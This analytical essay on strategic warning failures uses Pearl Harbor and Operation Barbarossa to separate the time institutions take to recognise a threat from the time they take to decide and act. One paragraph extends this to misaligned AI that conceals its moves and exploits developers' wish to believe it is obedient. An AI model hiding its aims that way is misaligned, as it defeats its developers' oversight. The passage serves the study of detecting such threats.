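# Warned but unconvinced: strategic warning failures and the time institutions take to accept a threat

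## What a warning is, and where the time goes between evidence and response

In intelligence work, to warn is to tell someone who can act that a threat exists, early enough for the action to help. Many governments employ people to do this, and a literature has developed on attacks that came as a surprise despite their warnings. Its founding text is Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which traced the surprise to a mass of irrelevant evidence crowding out the relevant. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, blamed the disbelief of political leaders rather than a failure by intelligence services to warn them.

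Both explanations are partly about time. Some time always passes between the first good evidence of a threat and a working defence against it. Officials spend part of that time accepting that the threat is real and part choosing what to do. Better decision procedures would help officials who believe a warning quickly and then argue for weeks about the response, but would do almost nothing for officials who take two months to believe it and two days to decide.

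### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is forming, early enough to prepare. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is about to happen. A country can have one without the other. From December 1944 to July 1945, Japanese officers watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East. Grabo, a veteran American warning analyst, writes in *Strategic Warning* that they correctly concluded the Soviet Union would attack in Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the Japanese army there had no immediate notice.

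Specialists disagree about how to distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Ramsey and Boerner's Cold War paper, *A Study in Indications Methodology*, distinguishes them by source. Tactical warning comes from detection devices once an attack is in motion, while strategic warning comes from estimates of the enemy's intentions as well as his actions. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes them by how specific the warning is. For him, tactical warning concerns an incident, with its perpetrator, target and timing, while strategic warning concerns a change in the level of danger that should make a government reassess its readiness. The handbook of the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network distinguishes them by time, with strategic warning months to years ahead, tactical warning hours ahead or less, and an "operational" category of days to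 weeks in between.

Proctor (2024) reviewed these definitions in *The Warning Renaissance* while on a fellowship from the intelligence directorate of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wants the profession to drop the distinction between strategic and tactical warning. One of his reasons is that if strategic warning means six months to two years, an office can disclaim any problem outside that period. Another is that threats develop at very different speeds, so no fixed number of months suits them all. The distinction still works if "early" means early enough to prepare for the threat in question.

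Davis's case for strategic warning rests on preparation. He cites scholars who argue that a government prepared for trouble, but without notice of the particular attack, limits the damage better than one that has notice but is unprepared. He uses the analogy of a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still buy good locks.

### Four stages

Wohlstetter borrowed two terms from radio engineering that are now standard in the field. A signal is evidence that points to the real threat, and noise is the mass of evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. The two look alike when they arrive. Grabo says that for at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US intelligence received about one report a month alleging that an attack would come on a particular date. The June report was a signal and the earlier ones were noise, but she sees no reason why analysts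 at the time should have given it more weight than the rest.

Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, sets out a four-link chain that she takes from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. An intelligence service collects evidence of the enemy's action or misses it; analysts interpret the evidence correctly or wrongly; decision-makers choose to act or not; and the action they take is the right one or the wrong one. The chain is good at showing how many places there are to fail. It has less to offer on delay, and it has no link for the official who reads a correct interpretation and does not credit it. For timing purposes a slightly different division works better:

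- Gathering evidence, which lasts until the institution holds enough to justify a response.
- Recognising the threat. Recognition latency is the time between an institution's holding adequate evidence and the point at which people with authority treat the threat as real.
- Deciding. Decision latency runs from that acceptance to the formal choice of a response.
- Implementing. Implementation time runs from the choice until the response takes effect.

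Recognizing a threat involves three separate tasks. Someone has to notice the evidence, someone has to interpret it correctly, and someone with authority has to believe it enough to accept the drawbacks of acting. In Korea in 1950, the failure began with the first task. American intelligence collected little on the North, which Grabo attributes mainly to disbelief that an attack would come. Where analysts did detect the North's final preparations, they read them as exercises. Disbelief can therefore weaken warning early on by limiting the evidence that is collected.

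The Dutch failure of 1940 is a clearer case, because the warning was both noticed and correctly read. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, regularly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when Hitler planned to attack, from the first date in November 1939 to the last, 10 May 1940. Hitler is said to have postponed 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, but the Dutch did not alert their forces. The Belgians, who were also weary of warnings, put theirs on general alert. Nearly all of Oster's reports had been accurate when he made them, but the plans had changed afterwards. Such delays are common enough that a good source will often look unreliable. Grabo cites a count of 162 operations with a set date, of which about 44 per cent ran late and only about half began on the planned day.

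Officials are reluctant to accept a warning because defensive measures cost money and use up goodwill whether or not the attack comes. Davis lists what holds them back even when the analysts have a sound case: other demands on their attention, the memory of earlier warnings that came to nothing, and the fear of paying for measures that prove unnecessary. He suspects that some officials before 11 September 2001 believed the warnings at one level but still did not commit to them. Proctor therefore counts persuasion as part of the warner's job, and writers on the subject often quote the retort "You warned me, but you didn't convince me," which is attributed to Henry Kissinger.

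This blurs the border between recognising and deciding. An official may accept a threat in a memo but not in a budget. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling treated the two problems separately. His list of what goes into a surprise includes decisions delayed by internal disagreement and people's failure to act until they are certain the moment has come, by which time, he adds, it is usually too late. Disagreement over what to do is part of decision latency, while waiting to be sure is part of recognition latency. In practice, the best outward sign that recognition has ended is that the people in charge are asking for options and choosing among them, and nobody in the room still disputes that the threat exists.

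Grabo argues that evidence often does not improve steadily as an attack approaches, which weakens the case for waiting to be sure. The most visible preparations, the big movements of troops and supplies, tend to happen weeks or months ahead. The remaining preparations are small and easy to hide, so the final days can bring fewer indications and even an apparent lull. Officials who wait for certainty may get it only a few hours before the attack, too late to make a new decision and carry it out. They also may not know what certainty would look like. Copple describes a planning session at which US officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an "unambiguous warning" and ended further apart than they had started.

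An institution can shorten recognition latency by accepting warnings on thinner evidence, but it will then have more false alarms, which are warnings that people act on although the threat does not materialise. Each false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe, so recognition latency may grow again later.

### The trouble with "adequate evidence"

Recognition latency starts when an institution holds adequate evidence, but no document records that date. Historians and commissions of inquiry assign it afterwards, knowing what happened, and this biases every case study, mostly in the same direction.

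Someone who knows the outcome can go back through the files and pick out the evidence that pointed to it. The political scientist Wirtz observes in the lecture *Theory of Surprise* that after a surprise there is generally accurate evidence, or even an eerily prophetic analysis, somewhere in the intelligence pipeline. The victims lacked the context that would have let them use it. Recognition looks slower than it was when the delay is measured from the earliest such evidence, which is tempting because some can nearly always be found.

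The files also bring together evidence that nobody had in one place at the time. Kirkpatrick's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, a CIA review of Wohlstetter, notes her qualification that no single official or office ever had every signal. When an institution is said to have "held" the evidence, one desk may have had half of it and another desk the rest. In that case the delay is still real, but it is a delay in assembling the evidence, and a sceptical minister is not to blame for it.

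People write histories of the warnings that came true. Nobody commissions an inquiry into the eleven or so reports of a Korean invasion that preceded the accurate one in June, though an analyst who treated the June report as adequate evidence would have had to treat the earlier ones as adequate too. A fair test of adequacy asks whether the evidence would have justified a response every time something similar turned up. The record rarely allows this test. The next best method is to give a range of dates when the evidence might have become adequate, and to check whether the conclusion still holds for the later dates.

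### When recognition is the binding constraint

The available window is the time between the first adequate evidence and the point after which a response no longer helps. A response is in time if recognition, decision and implementation together fit inside the window. The binding constraint is the stage that determines whether they fit, meaning that shortening the other stages would not make a late response timely.

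The stages between evidence and response follow one another, so saving a day in any of them brings the response forward by a day. If a response is five days late, cutting five days from the decision works as well as cutting them from recognition, even if recognition took twice as long. The longest stage is therefore not necessarily the one that must be shortened. Recognition must be shortened only when the response would be late even if deciding took no time.

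Suppose a response must take effect within 60 days. Officials take 58 days to accept the threat, 4 to choose a response and 10 to carry it out, so the response takes effect on day 72, 12 days late. If they chose a response instantly, it would take effect on day 68, which is still late. If they instead accepted the threat in half the time, it would take effect on day 43, with 17 days to spare.

The counterfactual test consists of two questions that can be applied to every case. Would the outcome change if deciding took no time? Would it change if recognising took no time? The answers combine in four ways, illustrated here with invented figures and a 60-day window in each.

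| Recognition, decision, implementation (days) | Total | Total if deciding takes no time | Total if recognising takes no time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58, 4, 10 | 72 | 68, late | 14, in time | Recognition binds |
| 4, 52, 10 | 66 | 14, in time | 62, late | Decision binds |
| 30, 25, 10 | 65 | 40, in time | 35, in time | Neither binds alone; time saved in either would do |
| 10, 5, 65 | 80 | 75, late | 70, late | Neither; the response takes too long to carry out |

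The hindsight problem affects the two questions unequally. In the 60-day example, suppose a critic thinks the evidence was adequate only from day 20. The window and the recognition latency both shrink by 20 days, but the response is still twelve days late, and a faster decision still would not have prevented the failure. Whether earlier acceptance would have prevented it depends more on when the evidence became adequate. Deciding and implementing take 14 days, so officials had to accept the threat by day 46. If the evidence became adequate only on day 50, even immediate acceptance would have been too late, and the fault lay with the gathering of evidence. The dispute is therefore about whether the evidence was adequate by day 46, which is much easier to argue about than the exact day it became adequate.

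Public health officials already track these delays in a similar way. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the early response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a retrospective study of five countries, found median times of 6, 0 and 8 days, but only a minority of events met all the targets. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025. Officials met the detection target in 85 per cent of events, the notification target in 73 per cent and the response target in 83 per cent, but met all three in only half. Many responses can be late even when the average for each stage is good, so the test has to be applied case by case. Unlike the test, the target sets a separate limit for each stage,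 so an outbreak can miss it because of a slow notification even if the whole response was quick.

This arithmetic simplifies what happens. The stages overlap, because staff can draw up plans while their superiors still doubt the threat. Implementation time also varies. Proctor describes the Pentagon's model of a "decision space" that narrows as a threat approaches, and officials who come to believe late can choose only among the quick measures. Being in time is usually a matter of degree. Davis would judge a warning by the damage it helps to limit, and by that standard a response on day 72 may still be very useful. Some threats have a fixed deadline, such as the hour of an air raid. In an epidemic, the harm from delay builds more gradually, so the useful question is how much worse each lost day makes things.

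All this is relevant to a newer threat, misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The concern is an AI system that conceals its moves. Armies conceal theirs too, but Grabo thought major deployments almost impossible to hide completely, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of a troop build-up would be for software. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel in Israeli military intelligence who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that deception succeeds when it reinforces what the victim already thinks, and the developers of an AI system would mostly like to think that it is doing what they asked. People might have adequate evidence and not believe it, or they might not get adequate evidence until it was too late to act. These two failures need quite different remedies, and quicker decisions would help with neither.

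## Pearl Harbor, 1941

At 7:55 a.m. on Sunday 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The two countries were at peace, and Japanese envoys were still negotiating in Washington. Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) found that in less than two hours the United States suffered 3,435 casualties and had 188 aircraft and eight battleships lost or severely damaged. The Japanese lost 29 aircraft, five midget submarines and fewer than a hundred men.

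No American saw the Japanese ships cross the northern Pacific. But the US government had expected war with Japan for more than a week before the attack and had told its commanders so. Its codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. The inquiries that followed left an unusually full record of who knew what, although many witnesses testified years later and had reputations to protect.

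### What Washington could read

In September 1940 US Army codebreakers worked out the design of PURPLE, the cipher machine that Japan used for secret messages to its embassies. Codebreaking historian David Kahn describes the results in a 1991 essay available on HistoryNet. By late 1941 the Americans were solving most PURPLE messages within hours. Intelligence officers carried the important ones in locked briefcases to the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and a few senior officers, then took them back and burned them. The cover name for this material was MAGIC.

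The codebreakers did less well with other Japanese systems. Messages in the better consular codes took an average of a week to reach a reader, and 10 to 15 per cent never did. In the main naval code, analysts could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message. Washington could therefore follow Japan's diplomacy almost as it happened but knew very little about its navy's plans.

On 5 November Tokyo told its ambassadors that if the Americans rejected its current proposal for a settlement, it would submit an "absolutely final" one. On 26 November the United States answered that final proposal with its own terms, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull told the armed services that he had no further hope of an agreement.

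### The war warning of 27 November

The next day Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, telegraphed Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning," he began. He told Kimmel to expect an aggressive Japanese move within a few days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, and ordered an "appropriate defensive deployment".

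Stark's warning did not mention Hawaii. According to the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th*, a digest of the Navy's evidence, he listed the places where his intelligence suggested Japan would attack, and he and his advisers thought a raid on Hawaii was possible but generally did not expect one. Admiral Turner, the war planner who drafted the telegram, testified that he had personally expected some kind of attack on Hawaii but left it out because the telegram concerned landings. His claim is hard to reconcile with another admiral's recollection that Navy Secretary Frank Knox, on reaching Hawaii after the attack, exclaimed that nobody in Washington had expected it, "even Kelly Turner".

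Turner also said his office expected Kimmel to send out scouts, put the carriers to sea and bring the ships to a high degree of readiness. Kimmel changed little. Admiral McMorris of his staff testified that the main movements were of aircraft to Midway and Wake, some delivered by the carriers. McMorris thought this deployment adequate, though he conceded that a long-distance air patrol from Oahu would also have been appropriate. Luckily, because of these deliveries, the Japanese pilots found no carriers in port.

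General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, also sent a warning that day to General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii. He told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short should undertake reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians, and report what he had done. Within an hour Short chose the first of three alert levels, which was designed to guard against sabotage. His whole report was: "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy."

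According to ibiblio's *Critical Period*, a chapter from the report of the Army's board of inquiry, Short told the board that everything indicated to him that the War Department expected nothing worse than sabotage. A higher alert would also have interrupted the training of his air crews, who were needed to ferry bombers to the Philippines. When nobody in Washington objected to his report, he was "a hundred percent convinced" that his superiors agreed with him. The secretary of war and the head of Army war plans had initialled the report without querying it, and Marshall could not remember seeing it.

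Marshall had sent similar messages to the Philippines, Panama and the West Coast, and all three commanders reported stronger measures than Short's. So the order was not too vague to act on, although the commander in Manila had more reason than Short to think it applied to him.

The Army and Navy failed to coordinate air reconnaissance. According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), Short assumed that Marshall's order to reconnoitre was a wording error. The Navy had agreed to fly the long-range patrols. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, on the Army board's findings, states that the Navy never told Short it was not flying them and that Short never checked. Officials in Washington believed that the usual patrols around Oahu were continuing.

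### The last morning

Japan's reply to the American terms came in fourteen parts, which American codebreakers read on 6 and 7 December. The last part came with an instruction for the envoys to deliver the whole reply at 1 p.m. on Sunday, Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The reply contained no hint of an attack, and the envoys did not know one was planned.

At about noon, Marshall sent the commanders a further warning that an almost immediate break in relations was likely. It reached Hawaii after the bombing, according to the Roberts Commission, an early official inquiry whose findings appeared in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. Most of the other times below come from the National Park Service's *Remembering Pearl Harbor*, and the rest come from the commission. A few differ by some minutes between accounts.

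| Hawaii | Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3:50 | 9:20 | The minesweeper *Condor* sights a periscope near the harbour entrance |
| 6:10 | 11:40 | The first Japanese aircraft take off, about 200 miles away |
| 6:30 | 12:00 | Marshall sends his last warning |
| 6:37–6:47 | 12:07–12:17 | The destroyer *Ward* sights and sinks a submarine |
| 7:02 | 12:32 | Radar operators at Opana detect a large formation |
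| 7:12 | 12:42 | The *Ward*'s report reaches the naval base watch officer |
| 7:30 | 1:00 | The envoys' deadline |
| 7:55 | 1:25 | The attack on the harbour begins |
| 8:50 | 2:20 | The envoys, delayed by decoding, see Hull |
| 8:54 | 2:24 | The second wave arrives |

The *Condor* had passed its sighting to the *Ward*, whose crew searched and found nothing. When they saw a periscope at 6:37, following a repair ship towards the harbour, they opened fire and sank the submarine. The captain reported to the naval district that he had attacked a submarine in the defensive sea area. The watch officer received the report 25 minutes after the sinking and informed his chief of staff. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, the duty destroyer *Monaghan* got under way in response, and it later rammed and sank another midget submarine inside the harbour. The Navy thus believed the *Ward* enough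 to send a ship after submarines, but nobody took the report as a sign that aircraft were on their way.

At Opana, on the north shore, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were finishing an overnight training shift on one of the Army's six mobile radar sets when they saw an echo larger than any they had seen, about 130 miles to the north. Elliott reported it to the information centre. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was new to the job there and untrained, wrongly concluded that it came from twelve American B-17 bombers, which were in fact due from the mainland that morning. The two privates kept tracking the formation until 7:39, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. Elliott told the Joint Committee that they lost it 15 to 20 miles from the island, when echoes from the mountains obscured it.

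Congress declared war on 8 December, about a day after the attack, with a single vote against. The attack had removed any doubt about the threat and left Congress almost nothing to decide, so the declaration is weak evidence about decision latency, although it is often cited to show how fast a government can act once it is convinced. Short's choice of an alert is better evidence, because he decided within the hour despite an ambiguous order and real drawbacks to weigh.

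### Expecting war somewhere else

By 27 November nobody of importance in Washington or Hawaii doubted that war was close. Stark's telegram warning of it went out within a day of the American reply to Japan, so recognising the danger and deciding to pass it on took little time. But his officers did not accept that Japan might raid Hawaii from the air.

Senior American officials had considered an attack on Pearl Harbor months before it came. In January 1941 Knox wrote to the secretary of war listing the dangers to Pearl Harbor in order of probability, with bombing from the air first, torpedo planes second and sabotage third. Marshall wrote to Short in February that sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine were "the real perils of the situation". The senior air officers of the two services in Hawaii produced a joint estimate that treated air attack as the primary threat, and Short signed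 the agreements based on it. On 27 January Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a report that Japan would make a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in the event of trouble with the United States. The Navy forwarded it to the Pacific Fleet on 1 February, according to ibiblio's *Index of Exhibits* from the congressional hearings.

After the attack, most of the men who had warned of an air raid testified that they had not expected one. The Army board found the contrast "startling" and concluded that everyone from Knox down had expected an air attack all along. That is probably too harsh, because a staff officer can rank an air raid as the top danger without believing that one will happen soon. He may rank it first because it would do the most damage, or because it is the most likely form an attack on Oahu would take. This fits the Roberts Commission's finding, reported in Time,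 that Kimmel, Short and their principal staff officers had considered the possibility of air raids but believed without exception that the chances were "practically nil" while the fleet was at Pearl Harbor.

Pearl Harbor fits the earlier distinction between accepting a threat in a memo and accepting it in a budget well. The plans were good, but the daily arrangements showed that the commanders believed sabotage was the main threat. According to the National Park Service, ground crews at Wheeler airfield had taken most of the fighters out of their protective shelters, parked them in the middle of the field where they were easier to guard, and locked up the ammunition. Japanese pilots destroyed nearly a hundred aircraft there in a few minutes.

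### Wohlstetter and Schelling on why they expected wrong

The best-known explanation comes from Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which argued that Americans had the relevant materials but failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones". In a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, excerpted by SKMurphy, she wrote that a signal is hard to hear against the noise, particularly when you are listening for the wrong signal, and that a wealth of information may make it harder still. She compared hindsight to reading the last page of a detective story first.

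The record contains plenty of noise in Wohlstetter's sense. On 16 October the Navy warned Hawaii that Japan might attack the United States, though it thought a war with Russia more likely. Two days later the War Department told Short that no abrupt change in Japanese policy appeared imminent. Between August and December the codebreakers solved 20 Japanese messages about ship movements in Hawaii, which look suspicious in hindsight, but they also solved 59 about the Philippines. In the last weeks before the attack, several Japanese carriers vanished from the radio traffic, as they had in February and July. Both times American analysts had guessed, correctly, that the carriers were in home waters. They made the same guess in December, misled more by their earlier successes than by noise.

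Wohlstetter concluded that governments must accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. She did not think better analysts would solve the problem, and wrote that "no magic, in code or otherwise" would remove the uncertainty. In the later essay she recommended preparing a finer range of responses, so that officials could answer an ambiguous warning with a modest measure. Short had three levels of alert, and he thought the upper two would disrupt the ferrying of bombers. With a less disruptive intermediate step, he might have done more on the same evidence.

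She also wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision", which makes it hard to measure how long each takes. When the board asked Short why he had not prepared for the worst, he said both that Washington did not believe in anything beyond sabotage and that a higher alert would have disrupted training too much. It is impossible to know how far his concern about training shaped what he believed.

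Schelling's foreword blames the disaster less on noise in the warnings than on poor strategic analysis. He called it a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a government that was thoroughly alert, and wrote, "We just expected wrong." American planners were busy with the obvious Japanese moves and did not hedge against the one that Japan made. They treated the unfamiliar as improbable and the improbable as not worth serious thought, which he called a "poverty of expectations". They also overlooked that the fleet they kept in Hawaii to deter Japan was a superb target, without which Japan would not have attacked Hawaii.

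### Kahn's objection

Kahn thinks Wohlstetter was wrong. "There were no true signals," he writes. Tokyo did not tell its ambassadors or consuls about the plan, and nobody radioed a message to the strike force that mentioned Pearl Harbor, so codebreakers could not have learned of the plan from the intercepts. On this view, the United States had no spy in Tokyo, no reconnaissance over Japan, and too few intercepts to break the naval code, and a change of attitude among its officials would not have made up for that.

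Kahn has answers to most of the intercepts that later writers have cited as warnings. One told the consulate in Honolulu to divide the anchorage into areas when reporting where ships lay, which officers at the time took for Japanese thoroughness or a way of shortening messages. Another set up a code for use in weather broadcasts, which would have confirmed only that relations were bad. A retired analyst later found naval messages that seemed to him to point to Hawaii, including one with the date of the attack, but nobody had decrypted them before 7 December. Kahn is largely right about the intercepts, since messages an institution cannot read should not count as evidence it had.

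The missing carriers still count as a warning, though a weaker one. Their silence did not suggest an attack on Hawaii, but nobody knew where they were, and that was a reason to search. Kimmel knew by 2 December that they were missing, and the Dorn Report notes that he did not tell Short. The one o'clock deadline also counts as a warning that something might happen at that hour. Officers could see that it fell soon after dawn in Hawaii, but it would have fitted a night landing in Southeast Asia just as well.

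Grew's January report named Pearl Harbor, but it was a single report, ten months old by the time of the attack, and no commander could have kept a fleet on full alert that long because of it.

The *Ward*'s report and the Opana radar echo remain valid as warnings of an attack on Hawaii, because both came from American units there that had directly detected the attacking force. Kahn was writing about codebreaking and did not consider them. But they gave only about an hour's notice, so his claim still holds for the weeks before, when the United States had no evidence that Japan had chosen Pearl Harbor as a target.

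Whether the disaster was a failure of intelligence collection depends on whether the evidence had to be strong enough to predict the attack or only to justify readiness. It was not enough for a prediction, but readiness required only a formal warning of imminent war and the commanders' own judgement that an attack on Oahu would most likely come by air. They had both on 27 November. Three days earlier, Stark had warned of a possible "surprise aggressive movement in any direction", which did not rule out Hawaii.

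### Would speed have helped?

Short and Kimmel had ten days between the war warning of 27 November and the attack. If Short had decided instantly how to respond, he would have saved less than an hour and ordered the same sabotage alert. If both commanders had believed that day that an air raid was a real possibility, they would have had time to act. Short could have run the radar all day under a trained officer, dispersed his fighters and issued ammunition, and Kimmel could have kept his ships' guns manned. The Roberts Commission went further and found, as Papers Past reported, that the commanders had plans that would have prevented the disaster. Knox's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, included in the record of the congressional hearings, attributed almost all the damage to unreadiness and noted that both commanders had agreed with him.

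Recognising the threat in these ten days would probably have made the defeat much smaller without preventing it. Japan sent more than 300 aircraft, and a ready defence would have shot down more of them but not stopped them all. Units also cannot stay on high alert indefinitely. The fighter crews at Wheeler had been through a week of alerts and exercises, and the Sunday of the attack was their first in months at a more relaxed level. Kahn points out that the American forces in the Philippines had a PURPLE machine and were still surprised. Even so, recognition was the limiting factor then, because nothing else could have produced an adequate defence in time.

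A warning in the last hour would have affected aircraft and ships differently. Tyler dismissed the radar contact almost at once, so a faster decision would have gained no time. Had he believed it at 7:02, the defenders would have had 53 minutes before the bombing began. Army aircraft were on four hours' notice, so most fighters would still have been on the ground. Only an order at 3:50, based on a minesweeper's glimpse of a periscope, would have had them ready, about five minutes before the attack. For these aircraft the slow stage was implementation, because of the alert that Short had chosen ten days before.

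Ships could respond faster. Their crews could have manned the guns and closed the watertight doors well within 53 minutes. The closest test is the second wave, which arrived an hour after the first and met heavy anti-aircraft fire. The comparison is imperfect because the gunners had already seen the first attack and the second wave had no torpedo planes. Much of the damage to the battleships came in the opening minutes from torpedo planes flying low and level, so some warning would probably have saved lives and perhaps a ship or two. It might not have saved the *Arizona*, which blew up when a bomb dropped from 10,000 feet reached its magazines.

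If Marshall's telegram had arrived the moment he sent it, Short would have had 85 minutes' warning, more than the radar provided. But the telegram warned of a break in relations and did not indicate that Hawaii was the target, and Short had been reading similar warnings since October.

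## Operation Barbarossa, 1941

Before dawn on 22 June 1941, Germany launched Operation Barbarossa, its invasion of the Soviet Union. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact less than two years earlier. Moscow did not order a counterattack until several hours after sunrise. By then, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history, German troops had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the Carpathians and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks. German aircraft had destroyed Soviet planes on their airfields.

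For months, the Soviet leadership received reports that Germany would attack the Soviet Union, and some gave roughly the right season. The warnings sent to Hawaii had mostly pointed to other places. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a CIA historian's review of David Murphy's book of the same name, cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Murphy, a retired CIA officer, thinks the evidence was plain.

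### One man's decision

Stalin could order an alert at any time, without having to persuade a cabinet or consult an ally. He already ran the Communist Party, and on 6 May he became head of the government. Ministers and generals could make proposals, but Hill (2010), in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds*, a study of Soviet strategy that summer, calls Stalin the final arbiter of any decision.

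Moscow acted quickly once it was alarmed. On 21 June a German deserter, Alfred Liskov, told the Soviets that the invasion was due within hours. Moscow sent an alert to its border troops at midnight (Whaley, *Codeword BARBAROSSA*, 1973), so decision latency was a few hours at most. But the attack began only three or four hours after the alert, and the Germans found Soviet soldiers still in their barracks.

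Recognizing the threat and deciding how to respond are easier to tell apart in Barbarossa than at Pearl Harbor, though not perfectly. In Hawaii, it is hard to tell whether Short disbelieved in an air raid or simply did not want to interrupt training. Stalin had a weightier reason to hold back, because he thought an alert might itself bring on the war. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later defended the policy on those grounds. "We knew the war was coming soon," he said, arguing that Hitler would have attacked earlier if they had given him the slightest excuse. On this account, Stalin believed the warnings but chose to do nothing that Germany might notice, so any fault lay in the decision.

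Stalin's behaviour in June does not fit that account well. On 16 June he wrote on a report from an agent in German air force headquarters that the man was "not a 'source', but a disinformer". He had no reason to write that to his own officials if he privately believed the agent. Anderson (2000), reviewing a book by the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, notes that Stalin clung to his delusions even after the German attack had begun.

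Stalin did accept that Germany was a longer-term threat. In late April and early May he approved the transfer of troops to the west, and his government called up some reservists under cover of "large-scale wargames". His defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, drafted a plan for a pre-emptive strike, dated 15 May, which warned that Germany was fully mobilised and could strike first, by surprise. By Zhukov's account, Stalin had already rejected the idea sharply. He would not believe that Hitler would attack that summer, with Britain undefeated and without first making demands.

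### The warnings and what Moscow made of them

The earliest reports came about nine months before the invasion. The Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*, another review of Murphy, cites a source in Berlin who reported on 29 September 1940 that Hitler intended to "resolve problems in the east" the following spring. On 26 March 1941 the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff expected a German attack in two or three months, which was nearly right.

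Two of the most important agents, code-named Starshina and Korsikanets, worked in Berlin, the first at air force headquarters and the second in the economics ministry. In April both reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack. They described the preparations in their own departments in detail but could not give a definite date. In June Stalin called Starshina a disinformer.

Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy who worked in Tokyo as a German journalist, is much better known, but Hill thinks Sorge's reports were less useful at this stage. Sorge depended on what the German ambassador and military attaché told him, and before May he could not say when an attack would come or show that Germany was committed to one.

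Churchill's message rested on better evidence than Sorge's. British codebreakers had learned that German armoured divisions were moving between Romania and southern Poland as events in Yugoslavia changed. Churchill sent this information to his ambassador in Moscow on 3 April, and it took just over two weeks to reach Stalin. But Churchill had an obvious motive for sending it, since Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and stood to gain if the Soviet Union joined the war. Molotov later asked how anyone could have trusted Churchill on such a matter.

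Moscow had some grounds for this suspicion. Anderson points out that the British did try to deceive Stalin, for instance by playing up the possibility of a separate peace with Germany after Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Scotland in May. According to Steury, once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy to mislead him about German intentions, he took any hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation. He would therefore have seen further warnings from London as more evidence of the plot, so they could not have shortened the delay.

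Soviet codebreakers contributed little. In a University of Cambridge article, the historian Jonathan Haslam calls the damage that repression and technical backwardness did to the codes and ciphers service "shocking". This may be one reason Moscow depended so heavily on agents, whose honesty Stalin could always question.

Stalin had more than hearsay about the German army on his border. By 5 May, Soviet military intelligence counted between 103 and 107 German divisions concentrated against the Soviet Union, and it expected more. German reconnaissance aircraft had been crossing the border more and more often since late 1940. Soviet commanders had orders to leave them alone because Stalin wanted to show Germany that he was not about to attack. According to Zhukov's memoirs, at the end of May Stalin let German search parties look for the graves of soldiers killed in the First World War.

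Nobody could deny that the German divisions were there, so the argument was about their purpose. Hill observes that as long as they did not move, Moscow could explain them away by arguing that an attack would be irrational. Germany would be opening a second front while still at war with Britain, and it would be fighting for supplies that the Soviet Union was already delivering. Hill finds it ironic that the Soviet government, of all governments, overlooked Hitler's ideology.

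Historians can reasonably disagree about when this evidence became adequate. In *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, a thesis based on Soviet documents, Czak (2014) argues that the evidence was muddled, conflicting and easy to discount until the beginning of June, when it became clear. Recognition took more than seven weeks if the evidence was adequate at the end of April, or about three weeks on Czak's dating. In either case, the decision took less than a day.

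### Reporting to a man who shot people

Much of the evidence reached Stalin with a reassuring conclusion attached. General Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, wrote on 20 March that rumours and documents describing war that spring as inevitable had to be considered disinformation from British or German intelligence. By May he was reporting large numbers of German divisions, but Steury writes that he suppressed or altered reports that conflicted with what Stalin already thought. On 2 June Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, described the German deployments in accurate detail, then concluded that if Germany really wanted war, it would probably come through an agreement with Britain that ended the fighting in the west.

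Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, was an air force officer who insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, according to HistoryNet. He was shot in October 1941. The Washington Examiner presents his removal as Stalin's response to the warnings of an invasion, but it came before nearly all of them. It affected the reports that followed, because Golikov knew that Proskurov's candour had led to his dismissal. Golikov prospered, and Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, whose agents reported the German plans right up to the attack, kept his post through the war but fell into disgrace after it.

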